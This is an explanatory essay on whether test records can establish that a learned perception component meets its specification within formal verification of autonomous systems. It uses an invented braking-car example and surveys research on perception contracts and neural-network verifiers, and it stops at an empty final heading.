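# Whether passing tests can establish a learned component's specification

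## How the proof of a system relies on its components' specifications

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs or situations. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler this way, and want to do the same for cars, aircraft and robots.

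Such systems are usually too large to prove safe in one piece, so engineers prove that the whole system is safe if each part meets its own specification, and they check the parts separately. The proof about the whole system takes "this part meets its specification" as a premise, which means it assumes the statement without proving it.

Checking the parts is hardest when one of them is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds cars in camera images. The engineer often has no proof that such a component meets its specification, only a record of tests it passed. Someone then has to decide whether that record is good enough to use in place of a proof.

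### Contracts and premises

A component's specification is usually a contract that states what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes a contract as a pair (A, G), where A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. A component is a valid implementation if A ⇒ G ("if A holds, so does G") is true of it, and its surroundings are valid if A is true of them.

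When the assumption A is false, the contract A ⇒ G is true whatever the component does. For example, a camera network whose contract assumes clear weather still meets that contract in fog, even if all its outputs are wrong. The proof about the car can then no longer rely on the network's guarantee.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule for reasoning from contracts. The rule divides a system into one component, M1, and the rest, M2. If M1 satisfies the property wanted of the whole system, P, whenever an assumption A holds, and M2 makes A hold, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P. This proves P without analysing the two in combination. In the paper's example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The braking system and vehicle have the contract "if the network's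 output is 'red', speed falls to zero within three seconds". It remains to show that the network's output is "red" when the light is red. More complex rules cover components that depend on each other in a circle, and these rules need an argument by induction, for example over time, to be sound.

Writing a contract for a component does not establish that the component satisfies it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) treat a learned component's contract as a record of the conditions it should work under and the properties its outputs should have. They add that a guarantee about one component applies to the system only once someone has shown that the guarantee's assumptions hold in that system.

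Conventional software that has been proved correct can still fail when an assumption of the proof is false. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs of correctness. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the proved protocols. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. One server crashed because it relied on a single operating system call to return a client's whole request, and the call sometimes returned only part of it. A blog post of April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a similar outcome for a compression program. In 105 million automated test runs, no memory errors were found in the proved code, but one was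 found in supporting software that was assumed correct in the proof.

Those proofs contained no mistakes, but their conclusions did not apply where a premise failed. A premise about a neural network can fail in the same way.

### The braking example

This example and its numbers are invented. A car's emergency braking system uses a neural network that reads images from a forward camera and reports the distance to the car ahead 20 times a second. The network's contract assumes that the camera works, that it is daylight, and that a car ahead is in view. It guarantees that every report during a braking episode is within 2 metres of the true distance. An episode starts when a stationary car is 60 metres ahead and ends when the braking car has stopped.

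The car approaches at 20 metres per second or less and does not accelerate during the episode. On a dry road, full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so from speed *v* it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. The controller brakes fully whenever the reported distance is *v*²/16 + 3 metres or less.

To prove that the car never hits the one ahead, it is enough to show that the true distance is greater than the stopping distance, *v*²/16, at every report. This holds at the start, when the true distance is 60 metres and the stopping distance is at most 25 metres. Suppose it also holds at some later report.

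- If the controller brakes, the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount, so the first stays greater.
- If the controller does not brake, the report was above *v*²/16 + 3. The true distance was then above *v*²/16 + 1, because the report was off by at most 2 metres. The car covers at most 1 metre before the next report, so the true distance is still above *v*²/16.

A statement like this one, true at the start and preserved by every step, is an invariant. The proof uses the network's guarantee only in the second case, but it fails without it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 25.5 metres from the stationary car, and the network overestimates the distance once, by 3.5 metres, reporting 29. The controller therefore waits. A twentieth of a second later, the car has 24.5 metres left but needs 25 to stop, so even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits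 the stationary car at nearly 3 metres per second.

The evidence for the network is a test record of 3,000 braking episodes with no violation. In each episode, a laser rangefinder on the test car measured the true distance, and the episode counted as a pass if every distance the network reported was within 2 metres of the laser's measurement. The rangefinder is the test oracle, the general term for whatever determines whether an output passed. A human label can also be a test oracle.

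### What can be proved and what has to be tested

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, divide the work in a way that fits this example closely. Their subject is a programmed controller that acts on a neural network's estimates of the world. To show that it is safe, they argue, one must ensure

- (a) that the network meets its contract, and
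- (b) that the system stays safe in its environment if the network does.

Established methods of formal verification can handle part (b), and the two-case argument about the braking car is a small example. They write that part (a) "cannot be formally proven", and instead propose extensive testing on images from the field and on synthetic images that probe borderline and rare events. They also suggest monitoring the network in places with enough extra sensors to measure the ground truth.

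Their reason is that no formal specification exists of which images correspond to which true situation. Some properties of neural networks can still be proved. Păsăreanu and colleagues report proofs for a network that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft from five numbers, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. They proved that the network always gives the correct advice in 125 regions of that input space, and that it never gives particular wrong advice in 52 more. An engineer can state the acceptable output in terms of those five numbers, but not in terms of a camera image. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and no known formula picks out the ones that show a car 26 metres away.

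Astorga and colleagues prove a theorem that joins the two parts under two conditions. The network must meet its contract in every configuration that the system can reach, so even rare failures are ruled out. The model of the environment used in part (b) must also be able to match anything the real environment does. In the braking example, this second condition includes the assumption that the road is dry. If a wet road cuts the braking to 6 metres per second every second, the car needs 33 metres to stop from top speed, and even a flawless camera network does not prevent a crash. Tests of the network provide no evidence that the model matches the real environment, so an assessor needs other evidence for that condition.

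Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, make the same split, calling part (a) conformance and part (b) correctness. They describe earlier work in which researchers verified correctness by program analysis and checked conformance against data. Their own system is a simulated cruise control that estimates the distance to the vehicle in front. They added a correction built from data on the network's errors, and it kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. They suggest that the other 12 may be failures of conformance, meaning that the data had not captured how the network really behaves. This explanation is plausible, though the sample is small and simulated.

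In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a perception contract as both a specification for testing the learned component and a means of proving requirements on the whole system. For the braking car, the contract is "every report within 2 metres". The testers checked this on 3,000 episodes, but the proof relies on it holding in every episode.

### Three meanings of "established"

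People who work on such systems use "establish" and similar words in at least three ways. Whether the 3,000 passes establish that the network meets its contract depends on which meaning is used.

A proof shows that a claim holds for every input. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts proofs, simulated tests and plain assumptions as evidence for contracts. Its main example is again an emergency braking system, with a camera that comes without any guarantee. The tool assigns a contract probability 1 based on a proof only if the proof covers every possible trace, which is the step-by-step record of one run. The braking proof likewise needs the 2-metre guarantee to hold for every input. Passing tests could establish that guarantee only if they covered every case, which is impossible with camera images, so episode 3,001 may still contain a report that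 is 3.5 metres out.

A claim that a component meets its specification can state a violation rate, a distribution and a confidence level. The violation rate is the probability that the component breaks its specification on an input, or an episode, drawn from the distribution. The test distribution is how often different inputs appear in the tests, and the use distribution is how often they appear once the component is deployed. A difference between the two is a distribution shift. The confidence level is how often the method of computing a bound gives a correct bound over repeated sampling. Vin and colleagues build their tool on this idea. They call a procedure sound at confidence level *c* if, over many runs, at least a fraction *c* of the lower bounds it returns are correct.

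For the braking network, such a claim might be that the violation rate on the test distribution is at most 1 episode in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Three thousand passes can support this claim if the testers drew the episodes independently from that distribution. The rate is per episode rather than per image because the car is a closed loop, which means the component's outputs affect the inputs it receives next. For example, a report that makes the car brake changes what the camera sees a moment later.

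A good average score cannot replace a component's specification in the proof. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. A network whose typical error is 30 centimetres can still produce a report wrong enough to cause a collision. A claim based on testing also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Vin and colleagues note that the guarantees from their own simulated tests apply to the simulated system and do not account for how the real one differs.

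A responsible assessor, such as a regulator or the person at the manufacturer who signs the release, examines the evidence and accepts it as sufficient. The assessor often reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for how to build such arguments, a finished case should show that its evidence is relevant and strong and that its reasoning is valid.

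*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a probability inside a claim from confidence in the claim, which are easily confused. Its example is a forecaster who predicts sun all day. If such forecasts have failed one time in 20, the forecaster can attach 95 per cent confidence to this one, a figure that describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather. In the braking example, "1 episode in 1,000" is the probability inside the claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim also depends on whether the rangefinder was accurate and whether the testers drew their episodes independently, both of which the 95 per cent statistical confidence level assumes.

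The 3,000 passes can establish how often the network meets its contract on the test distribution, if the conditions on sampling and measurement hold, but not that it meets the contract for every input. Any claim about the road needs a further argument that the inputs there are distributed similarly. Whether an assessor accepts the contract as established depends on the rules the assessor works under and on how much harm a violation could do. The braking car's proof needs the guarantee to hold for every report, while the tests support only a rate. From that rate, the engineer cannot conclude that the car never hits the one ahead, and can at most hope to conclude that it seldom does.

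## Writing a specification that tests can check

The braking network's contract limits the error in a reported distance and does not mention images. A more obvious specification, such as "recognise pedestrians", would have to state for every possible image whether it shows a pedestrian. A formula over pixel values that did this correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

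Engineers can define some useful properties in terms of pixels. One is local robustness, which requires that a slight change to an image, such as a little extra brightness, leaves the output nearly the same. But local robustness doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, since a network that misses a pedestrian in one photograph and in every slightly altered copy of it is locally robust there.

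Hsieh, Li and colleagues observe in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that a lane is hard to define by pixel intensities, but the requirement that a lane-keeping system keep the car in its lane is fairly obvious. The specification can be derived from that requirement by working out which errors the system can tolerate in the estimated state, the few quantities on which the controller acts, such as distance and heading. Checking such a specification requires the true state, which the network never receives, so a test needs an oracle to supply it.

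### Perception contracts

A perception contract maps each true state to a set of estimates. When the controller acts on any estimate in that set, the system preserves its invariant, such as the one in the braking proof.

Astorga and colleagues derive a contract by starting from a proof that the system is safe when perception is perfect, which supplies the invariant. For each situation in which the invariant holds, and each possible estimate, they check whether the invariant would still hold after the controller acted on that estimate. An estimate is acceptable for a true state only if it passes this check in every situation that shares the state, for example at every speed. Any subset of the acceptable estimates is a valid contract.

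For the braking car, this derivation gives a looser contract than "within 2 metres". An underestimate can only make the car brake sooner, which preserves the invariant. If the car ahead is more than 26 metres away, any overestimate is harmless until the next report, because the braking car covers at most 1 metre in that time and still has the 25 metres it needs. At 26 metres or less, overestimates matter, but an error of up to 2 metres is harmless at every speed.

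For the same reason, a car in the middle of its lane tolerates more error than one at the edge. If the car is centered and pointing along the road, it can act on a bad estimate for a moment and still be in its lane when it gets a better one, whereas the same error at the edge can steer it over the line immediately.

A safe system can break a badly chosen invariant. Astorga and colleagues first required that the vehicle's deviation from the centre line, *V* = √(*d*² + *ψ*²), never grow, where *d* is the distance from the line and *ψ* the heading error. Near the centre, a tiny error can make the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side of the line, so the controller steers outwards and breaks the invariant, although the vehicle is in no danger. They then allowed *V* to grow as long as it stayed below a threshold.

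The full set of acceptable estimates is often too complicated to write down, so a program searches for a simpler contract. A learning algorithm proposes a formula satisfied by all the harmless pairs of true and estimated states from a set of training images. A solver then looks for a pair that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair as a counterexample and tries again.

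They tried the program on a simulated lane-tracking vehicle, with 24,144 images from random positions on three kinds of road, by day and at dawn. They divided the positions and headings into 40 regions. With the relaxed invariant and speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the program found a contract for every region. To test the contracts, they ran the vehicle 800 times, for 20 seconds each, with the network in control. The contracts classified 99.89 per cent of estimates correctly in regions where every training image had been harmless, and 88.57 per cent elsewhere. For a simulated robot that drives between rows of maize, they used 7,733 images and 400 test runs, and the corresponding figures were 100 and 99.49 per cent.

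These percentages measure how often the contracts classify estimates correctly, not how often the networks satisfy the contracts. A classification is correct if the contract accepts an estimate that preserves the invariant or rejects one that does not. Astorga and colleagues state that both systems are unsafe with their current networks. For example, when the lane-tracking vehicle is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, the network often fails and the controller steers the vehicle off the road. The experiments are good evidence that the contracts separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, but they don't show that the networks meet the contracts.

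One of their test images shows why a tester should check the contract as well as whether the vehicle stayed safe. The road had three lanes, but the network detected two and misplaced the vehicle. The invariant still held at low speed, so a test that checked only the outcome would have passed. But the estimate violated the contract, because the same error would have broken the invariant at higher speed.

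Li and colleagues used a simulated aircraft landing to find the conditions that a contract must assume. As the aircraft approaches from 2.3 kilometres before touchdown, a network picks out points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm uses them to compute the aircraft's position. For each true state, the contract permits estimates within a certain radius of a centre, with the radius and centre both fitted to data. A verification tool computes everywhere the aircraft could go if all its estimates met the contract. If that region extends outside the safe corridor, the method discards lighting conditions in which perception is poor and fits the contract again.

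After 12 rounds, the tool could prove that the landing was safe if every estimate met the contract. The discarded conditions included some with nearly normal ambient light, in which glare from the sun hid the runway's features. All 30 new simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the discarded conditions failed. However, some 400 of the roughly 30,000 estimates in the safe landings fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof covers only landings with no such estimate, so it does not explain why these were safe. The aircraft could evidently tolerate some errors that the contract did not allow.

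In the simulated cruise control of Miao and colleagues, contract failures coincided with crashes or lane departures. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe when the controllers used true values, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe when they used the networks' estimates. Their correction uses a contract in reverse to find the set of true states that could have produced an estimate. On data they had not used to build it, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. In the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe with the correction, they found moments when the set did not contain the true state. The same check on the 33 scenarios that the correction made safe would show how often the system stays safe despite such moments.

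### The weakest assumption about the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive a specification without using the network. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite-state machine and compute which sequences of estimates would keep the system safe.

1. They check that the machine is safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults that have nothing to do with the network.
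2. They let the estimates take any value and mark every violation of the safety property as an error.
3. They work backwards from the errors. A state also counts as an error if the machine can move from it to an error before the network's next estimate.
4. They merge states that the same sequence of true states and estimates can lead to. If one of the merged states is an error, they treat them all as errors.
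5. They delete the errors. Sequences that the machine can never produce remain, so the result places no restriction on them.

The remaining assumption is the weakest one under which the system is safe. A camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole system, as modelled, satisfies the safety property. A stricter specification would therefore rule out some networks that are safe to use.

Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. It must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction, and a network estimates its distance and angle from the line. Their coarsest model divides each quantity into three bands, which gives nine possible estimates.

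The results resemble those for the car in its lane. When the aircraft is central and pointing straight ahead, all nine estimates are acceptable for the next step. When it is far to the right but pointing straight ahead, six are acceptable. When it is far to the right and pointing right, only three are acceptable, and all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. The network may misjudge the aircraft's position there, as long as the controller still turns left.

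This specification refers to the true state, so a tester needs an oracle to check it. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a version that refers only to the sequence of estimates. A tester can check that version on unlabelled video, but it is more restrictive because it must exclude any sequence that could be unsafe for some true state. They estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated the probability that it would violate this version during a run. That probability tended to 1 as the run grew longer, for both a more accurate and a less accurate network. A violation means that the estimates alone could no longer guarantee that the aircraft was on the taxiway, not that the aircraft had left it.

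### How much error to permit

The tolerance has to be tight enough for the proof of the system to hold, but if it is any tighter, the network fails tests because of errors that would never have caused harm.

In the braking example, the controller's margin of 3 metres covers 1 metre of travel between reports and 2 metres of error. A network that is accurate only to within 4 metres would need a margin of 5 metres, and the car would start braking earlier. The engineer can accept earlier braking, but has to redo the proof with the new numbers.

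A contract derived from safety alone can also accept a useless component. A network that always reported a distance of zero would satisfy the looser braking contract, since underestimates don't make the car less safe, but the car would brake constantly. The limit of 2 metres on errors in both directions rules this out. At top speed, the car then starts braking no more than 30 metres from the car ahead.

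Li and colleagues required 90 per cent of estimates to meet the contract in the landing study, but only 70 per cent in the racing drone study, because the drone's perception was highly sensitive. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe. The contract was therefore useful for finding bad conditions. But the network may violate it in up to 30 per cent of estimates, so the contract cannot be used as a premise that always holds.

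### One frame or a whole episode

The tester also has to choose the unit that passes or fails. A braking episode from 20 metres per second lasts about four seconds and contains about 80 reports, so 3,000 episodes contain about 240,000. Counting these as 240,000 independent passes would be wrong, because successive images are a twentieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so a network that handles one correctly will very probably handle the next.

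A violation rate per frame does not determine the rate per episode. Suppose another network broke the contract in 240 of the 240,000 reports. Those violations could fill 3 of the 3,000 episodes, or they could be spread one each over 240 episodes, which is 8 per cent. The braking proof fails if a single report in an episode violates the contract, so the rate per episode is the right one to use for the proof.

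The share of estimates that meet the contract also depends on how testers collect the images. In the landing study, 92.4 per cent of estimates met the contract on images sampled across the range of positions, against 98.6 per cent on images from complete simulated landings. The perception system and the contract were the same, but in complete landings the controller keeps the aircraft near its intended path, where perception may be easier. For the drone, Li and colleagues sampled the images along the planned path, and the shares still differed, at 72.4 per cent on those images and 93.6 per cent in complete simulated flights.

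An episode needs a fixed beginning and end, or the rate has no clear meaning. A network with a small constant chance of error will fail if the episode is long enough, as the taxiing calculation illustrates. The record should also keep the individual frames, because an engineer who knows only that an episode failed cannot tell whether the network was briefly wrong or lost the car ahead altogether.

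### When the oracle is wrong

A simulation provides the true state exactly, but on a road the true state comes from an instrument or a person, and either can be wrong.

Instruments often have timing problems. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) landed a small drone on a pad that it located by camera. Their software placed the pad in the room by combining the camera's estimate with the drone's position from a motion-capture system. The two were not synchronised, which caused most of the perception error.

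A test oracle can have the same fault. Suppose the laser reading in the braking tests is a twentieth of a second older than the image. At 20 metres per second, the true distance might be 26 metres when the laser reading is still 27. A report of 29 metres would pass, although it is 3 metres too high.

If the engineer knows a limit on the oracle's error, a stricter pass mark solves the problem. When every laser reading is within *e* metres of the true value, a report within 2 − *e* metres of the reading must be within 2 metres of the true value. If the readings can be off by up to 1 metre, the pass mark should be 1 metre rather than 2.

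Human labels are harder to correct in this way because a pedestrian label is usually right or wrong, with no small error to allow for. Some disagreements between labellers come from the specification itself. If it has no rule for a person on a scooter, a reflection in a shop window or a figure on a poster, two careful labellers can give different answers.

Engineers are also more likely to notice a wrong label when it makes a test fail than when it makes one pass. If a labeller marks a pedestrian who is not there and the network correctly reports none, the test fails, and an engineer will probably look at the image and find the mistake. If the labeller and the network both miss a pedestrian in the dark, the test passes and nobody has a reason to check the image. Correcting labels only after failures therefore removes false alarms but leaves the missed violations, which can make the statistical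 bound too optimistic.

A network is especially likely to share the test labellers' mistakes if the same people labelled its training data. One way to detect this is to recheck a random sample of passed tests against a better oracle, such as a second team with higher-resolution images or a sensor that works in the dark.

### Contracts fitted to the test data

Astorga and colleagues' program builds a contract that includes every harmless pair in its training data. The researchers cite this agreement, along with further monitoring, as grounds for confidence that the network satisfies the contract. The agreement does not support that conclusion, because the program keeps searching until the contract fits the data. In the extreme case, a contract that listed exactly the estimates already observed would fit the old data perfectly but might reject every new estimate.

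Li and colleagues face a subtler version of the problem. They want to bound *p*, the true probability that an estimate meets the contract, from the fraction *p̂* that did so in *n* samples. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, which gives, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With 40,000 samples and *δ* = 0.001, the amount subtracted is about 0.9 percentage points. But the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before anyone draws the samples. In the landing study, the program set the contract's radius so that the required share of these same samples would fall inside it, after discarding conditions with large errors. The 92.4 per cent is therefore partly a result of the fitting. The 30 later simulations are better evidence, because the program had not used them.

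Sun and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for fitting the contract to the data by adding a term proportional to √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the contract and *N* is the number of samples. A contract with more adjustable parameters therefore needs more data to support it. The researchers also measured the error on a separate test set and found it was below 0.2 per cent.

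Using test results to set a single number in the specification weakens the evidence only slightly. If the engineer had set the braking tolerance to the largest error in 3,000 independent episodes, the chance that the next episode would exceed it would be at most 1 in 3,001, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure. The same reasoning does not apply to a formula with many parts, or to a tolerance that the engineer revised several times after looking at the failures.

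A proof that the car is safe if the contract holds is equally valid whether the contract came from a formula, a guess or a search through test results. But if it came from test results, the claim that the network meets the contract needs fresh evidence. The engineer should therefore settle the contract, the unit of test and the pass mark before collecting the 3,000 episodes.

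## What a proof establishes and what tests establish

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but it had to be able to get every one right because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would need.

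Testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot rule out a fault on an input they have not tried. A circuit that multiplies every pair of numbers correctly except one passes the same tests as a perfect circuit, unless the testers try that pair. Likewise, a braking network that overestimates the distance only behind a mirrored tanker passes the same 3,000 tests as one that never overestimates it, if none of those tests included such a tanker.

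Dijkstra's remark means that testers who know nothing else about a component cannot infer from its correct outputs on some inputs that it will be correct on all the others. Randomly drawn tests can still support a claim about how often the component fails. Testers can also reach conclusions about untested inputs if they know enough about how the component works to deduce its outputs. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the structure of the mechanism into account.

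### Proof and testing compared

| | Proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input that the model covers | The inputs tried |
| Dependence on a distribution | None | Any claim about untried inputs needs a stated distribution, and tests drawn from it |
| Dependence on the specification | Someone must write all of it in mathematics | An oracle must judge each output, and can be a person |
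| Object examined | A mathematical model of the component and its surroundings | The real component, if the testers use the real equipment |
| Cost after a change | Engineers must redo every part of the proof that relied on what changed | Repeating the tests may be cheap, but the old passes describe the old version |

The braking proof holds for every speed up to 20 metres per second, so it doesn't matter whether drivers usually approach at 10 or at 19. The test results do depend on conditions such as the usual approach speed, but the tests used a real camera on a real road. If the lens distorts the image in cold weather, a test on a cold day can reveal the fault even if no engineer had thought of it, whereas a proof can't reveal a fault that its model leaves out.

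Neither method protects against a wrong specification. If someone had typed 20 metres instead of 2 in the braking contract, the network would have passed its tests more easily. The proof of the whole car would have exposed the mistake, because the car is not safe with errors of 20 metres. Nothing similar exposes an omission in the property required of the whole car. For example, "the car never hits the one ahead" allows the car to brake so often that other cars run into it from behind.

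Updating a proof after a system changes takes a lot of work. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) describe re-verification as inevitable and draw lessons on organising a proof to better survive change. They studied Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. A change to conventional software often leaves most of the code as it was, but retraining a neural network can change every number in it, so an engineer cannot assume that any part of an earlier proof about the network still holds.

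### When a finite set of tests amounts to a proof

The simplest case is a component with few enough inputs to try them all. The newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that takes a date. Testing it on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million tests, proves it correct for those dates. This works only if the output depends on the date alone, because if it also depends on what the program did earlier, a date that passed once may fail later.

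Knowing a component's structure can reduce the number of tests much further. Suppose an engineer has read the code that computes the braking car's stopping distance and knows that it evaluates some polynomial in the speed *v*, of degree at most 2. The specification is *v*²/16. If three tests at speeds of 0, 8 and 16 return 0, 4 and 16 metres, the code returns the right answer for every speed.

The values at *d* + 1 distinct points determine a polynomial of degree at most *d*. If two such polynomials agreed at all of those points, their difference would have degree at most *d* and at least *d* + 1 zeros. Only the zero polynomial satisfies both conditions, so the two polynomials must be identical.

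The limit on the degree has to come from somewhere other than the tests. The formula

*v*²/16 − 0.01 *v*(*v* − 8)(*v* − 16)

also gives 0, 4 and 16 at the three speeds, but it has degree 3. At 20 metres per second it gives 15.4 metres, when the car needs 25.

A limit on how fast the output can change works in a similar way. Suppose a component has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a known formula gives the correct output. An engineer divides each input's range into 100 equal intervals and tests every combination of midpoints. Every possible input is then within 0.005 of a tested one on each axis. Suppose the engineer also knows that the component's error, in metres, never changes by more than 20 times the largest change in any input. The error at any input then differs by at most 0.1 metres from the error at the nearest tested point. If the error is at most 1.9 metres in every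 test, it is at most 2 metres everywhere.

Testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs takes 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, tests. A computer that runs 100,000 a second finishes in about 28 hours. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs, so the same grid would require 10 to the power of 3.6 million tests. Even with only two values for each input, the number of tests would have more than 540,000 digits.

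### Why a trained network rarely offers such structure

Training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training does not limit how sharply the output may change between those examples.

An engineer can calculate a limit afterwards by multiplying together the most that each layer of the network can magnify a difference in its inputs. This limit is valid but usually far too high, because the layers' worst cases seldom coincide. If each of six layers can at most triple a difference, the calculated limit is 3⁶, or 729. With a limit of 729 instead of 20, the error in the example could change by 3.6 metres between a grid point and the points around it, so passing every test on the grid would not prove that the error stays within a tolerance of 2 metres. Reducing that possible change to 0.1 metres would take a grid about 36 times finer on each of the five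 axes, which means some 60 million times as many tests.

For images, most points of the grid also have no correct output. Almost every combination of pixel values looks like random noise, so there is no correct answer to how far away the car is, and no oracle could judge whether the component passed.

### Neural-network verifiers and ACAS Xu

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network from its weights. Verifiers work best on networks made mostly of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two cases, and its output is a linear function of its inputs in each.

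A network of two units shows the method. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

for *x* between 0 and 2, and suppose the property to prove is that *y* is never above 1.

1. The verifier bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. This neither proves the property nor refutes it.
2. The verifier splits the problem at *x* = 1, where the second unit changes from one case to the other.
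3. For *x* up to 1, the second unit outputs zero, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. For *x* above 1, both sums are positive and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but with 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A verifier is therefore useful only if its bounds let it discard nearly all of them in bulk.

The classic benchmark for such programs is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that compute turning advice to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 units in six layers. In 2017 the verifier Reluplex, which splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, became known for proving properties of these networks. Its runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

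ACAS Xu is now an easy problem for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe an annual competition that drew 8 teams in 2025 and 11 in 2026. In 2026, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, and three verifiers answered all of them. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47. A project that sets out to prove a premise therefore has to be ready to find that the premise is false.

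Image networks are harder to verify. The table gives the verifier that settled the most questions on each set in 2026. "Refuted" means the verifier found a counterexample.

| Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of 32 × 32 images in 100 classes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifier of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes | 139 | 39 | 22 |
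| Six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whoever proposed each set of questions chose its difficulty, so these figures are not success rates for image networks in general. For the two sets on small images, the proposers removed questions that a simple method could already answer. For the six classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the proposer deliberately included questions that a leading verifier had failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a verifier can answer questions about a network, since one answered all 18 questions about the largest network in the table, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to vary.

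### Why robustness is not correct perception

Nearly all the image questions concern local robustness around a photograph that the network labels correctly. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is one brightness step out of 255. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images, far more than anyone could test. These images all look the same to a human eye, and a proof about them gives no information about another car, the same car a metre closer, or the same road in rain.

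One set of questions in the 2026 competition used camera movement instead of changes in brightness. The leading verifiers settled 99 of the 100 questions, and in 93 they proved that an object keeps its label when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The braking car moves up to a metre between two reports, which is 100,000 times as far.

The correct label in each of these proofs comes from a person who looked at the photograph, so a verifier cannot extend the proof to unlabelled photographs. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network that labels 83.54 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.04 per cent of all the images, the label is correct and also provably stable under changes of up to two brightness steps. For a new, unlabelled photograph, these figures give only an estimated chance of success, and the estimate assumes that the photograph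 resembles the test images. Each proof covers every input near its own photograph, but any claim about photographs in general still rests on testing.

Another set is much closer to the braking example. A generator network draws an image of a car at a requested distance, using four other numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, and verifiers check whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The leading verifiers proved that it does for 8 of 21 small input regions, refuted it for 12 and left 1 undecided.

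This proves a claim about perceived distance, but only for images that the generator can produce. To use the proof for a car, an engineer would still need evidence that those images include, or closely match, whatever the camera will record. That evidence has to come from comparing them with real images, which is a form of testing. The approach therefore relies on tests of the generator instead of tests of the distance network, which helps only if the generator is easier to check.

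### How proofs have failed in practice

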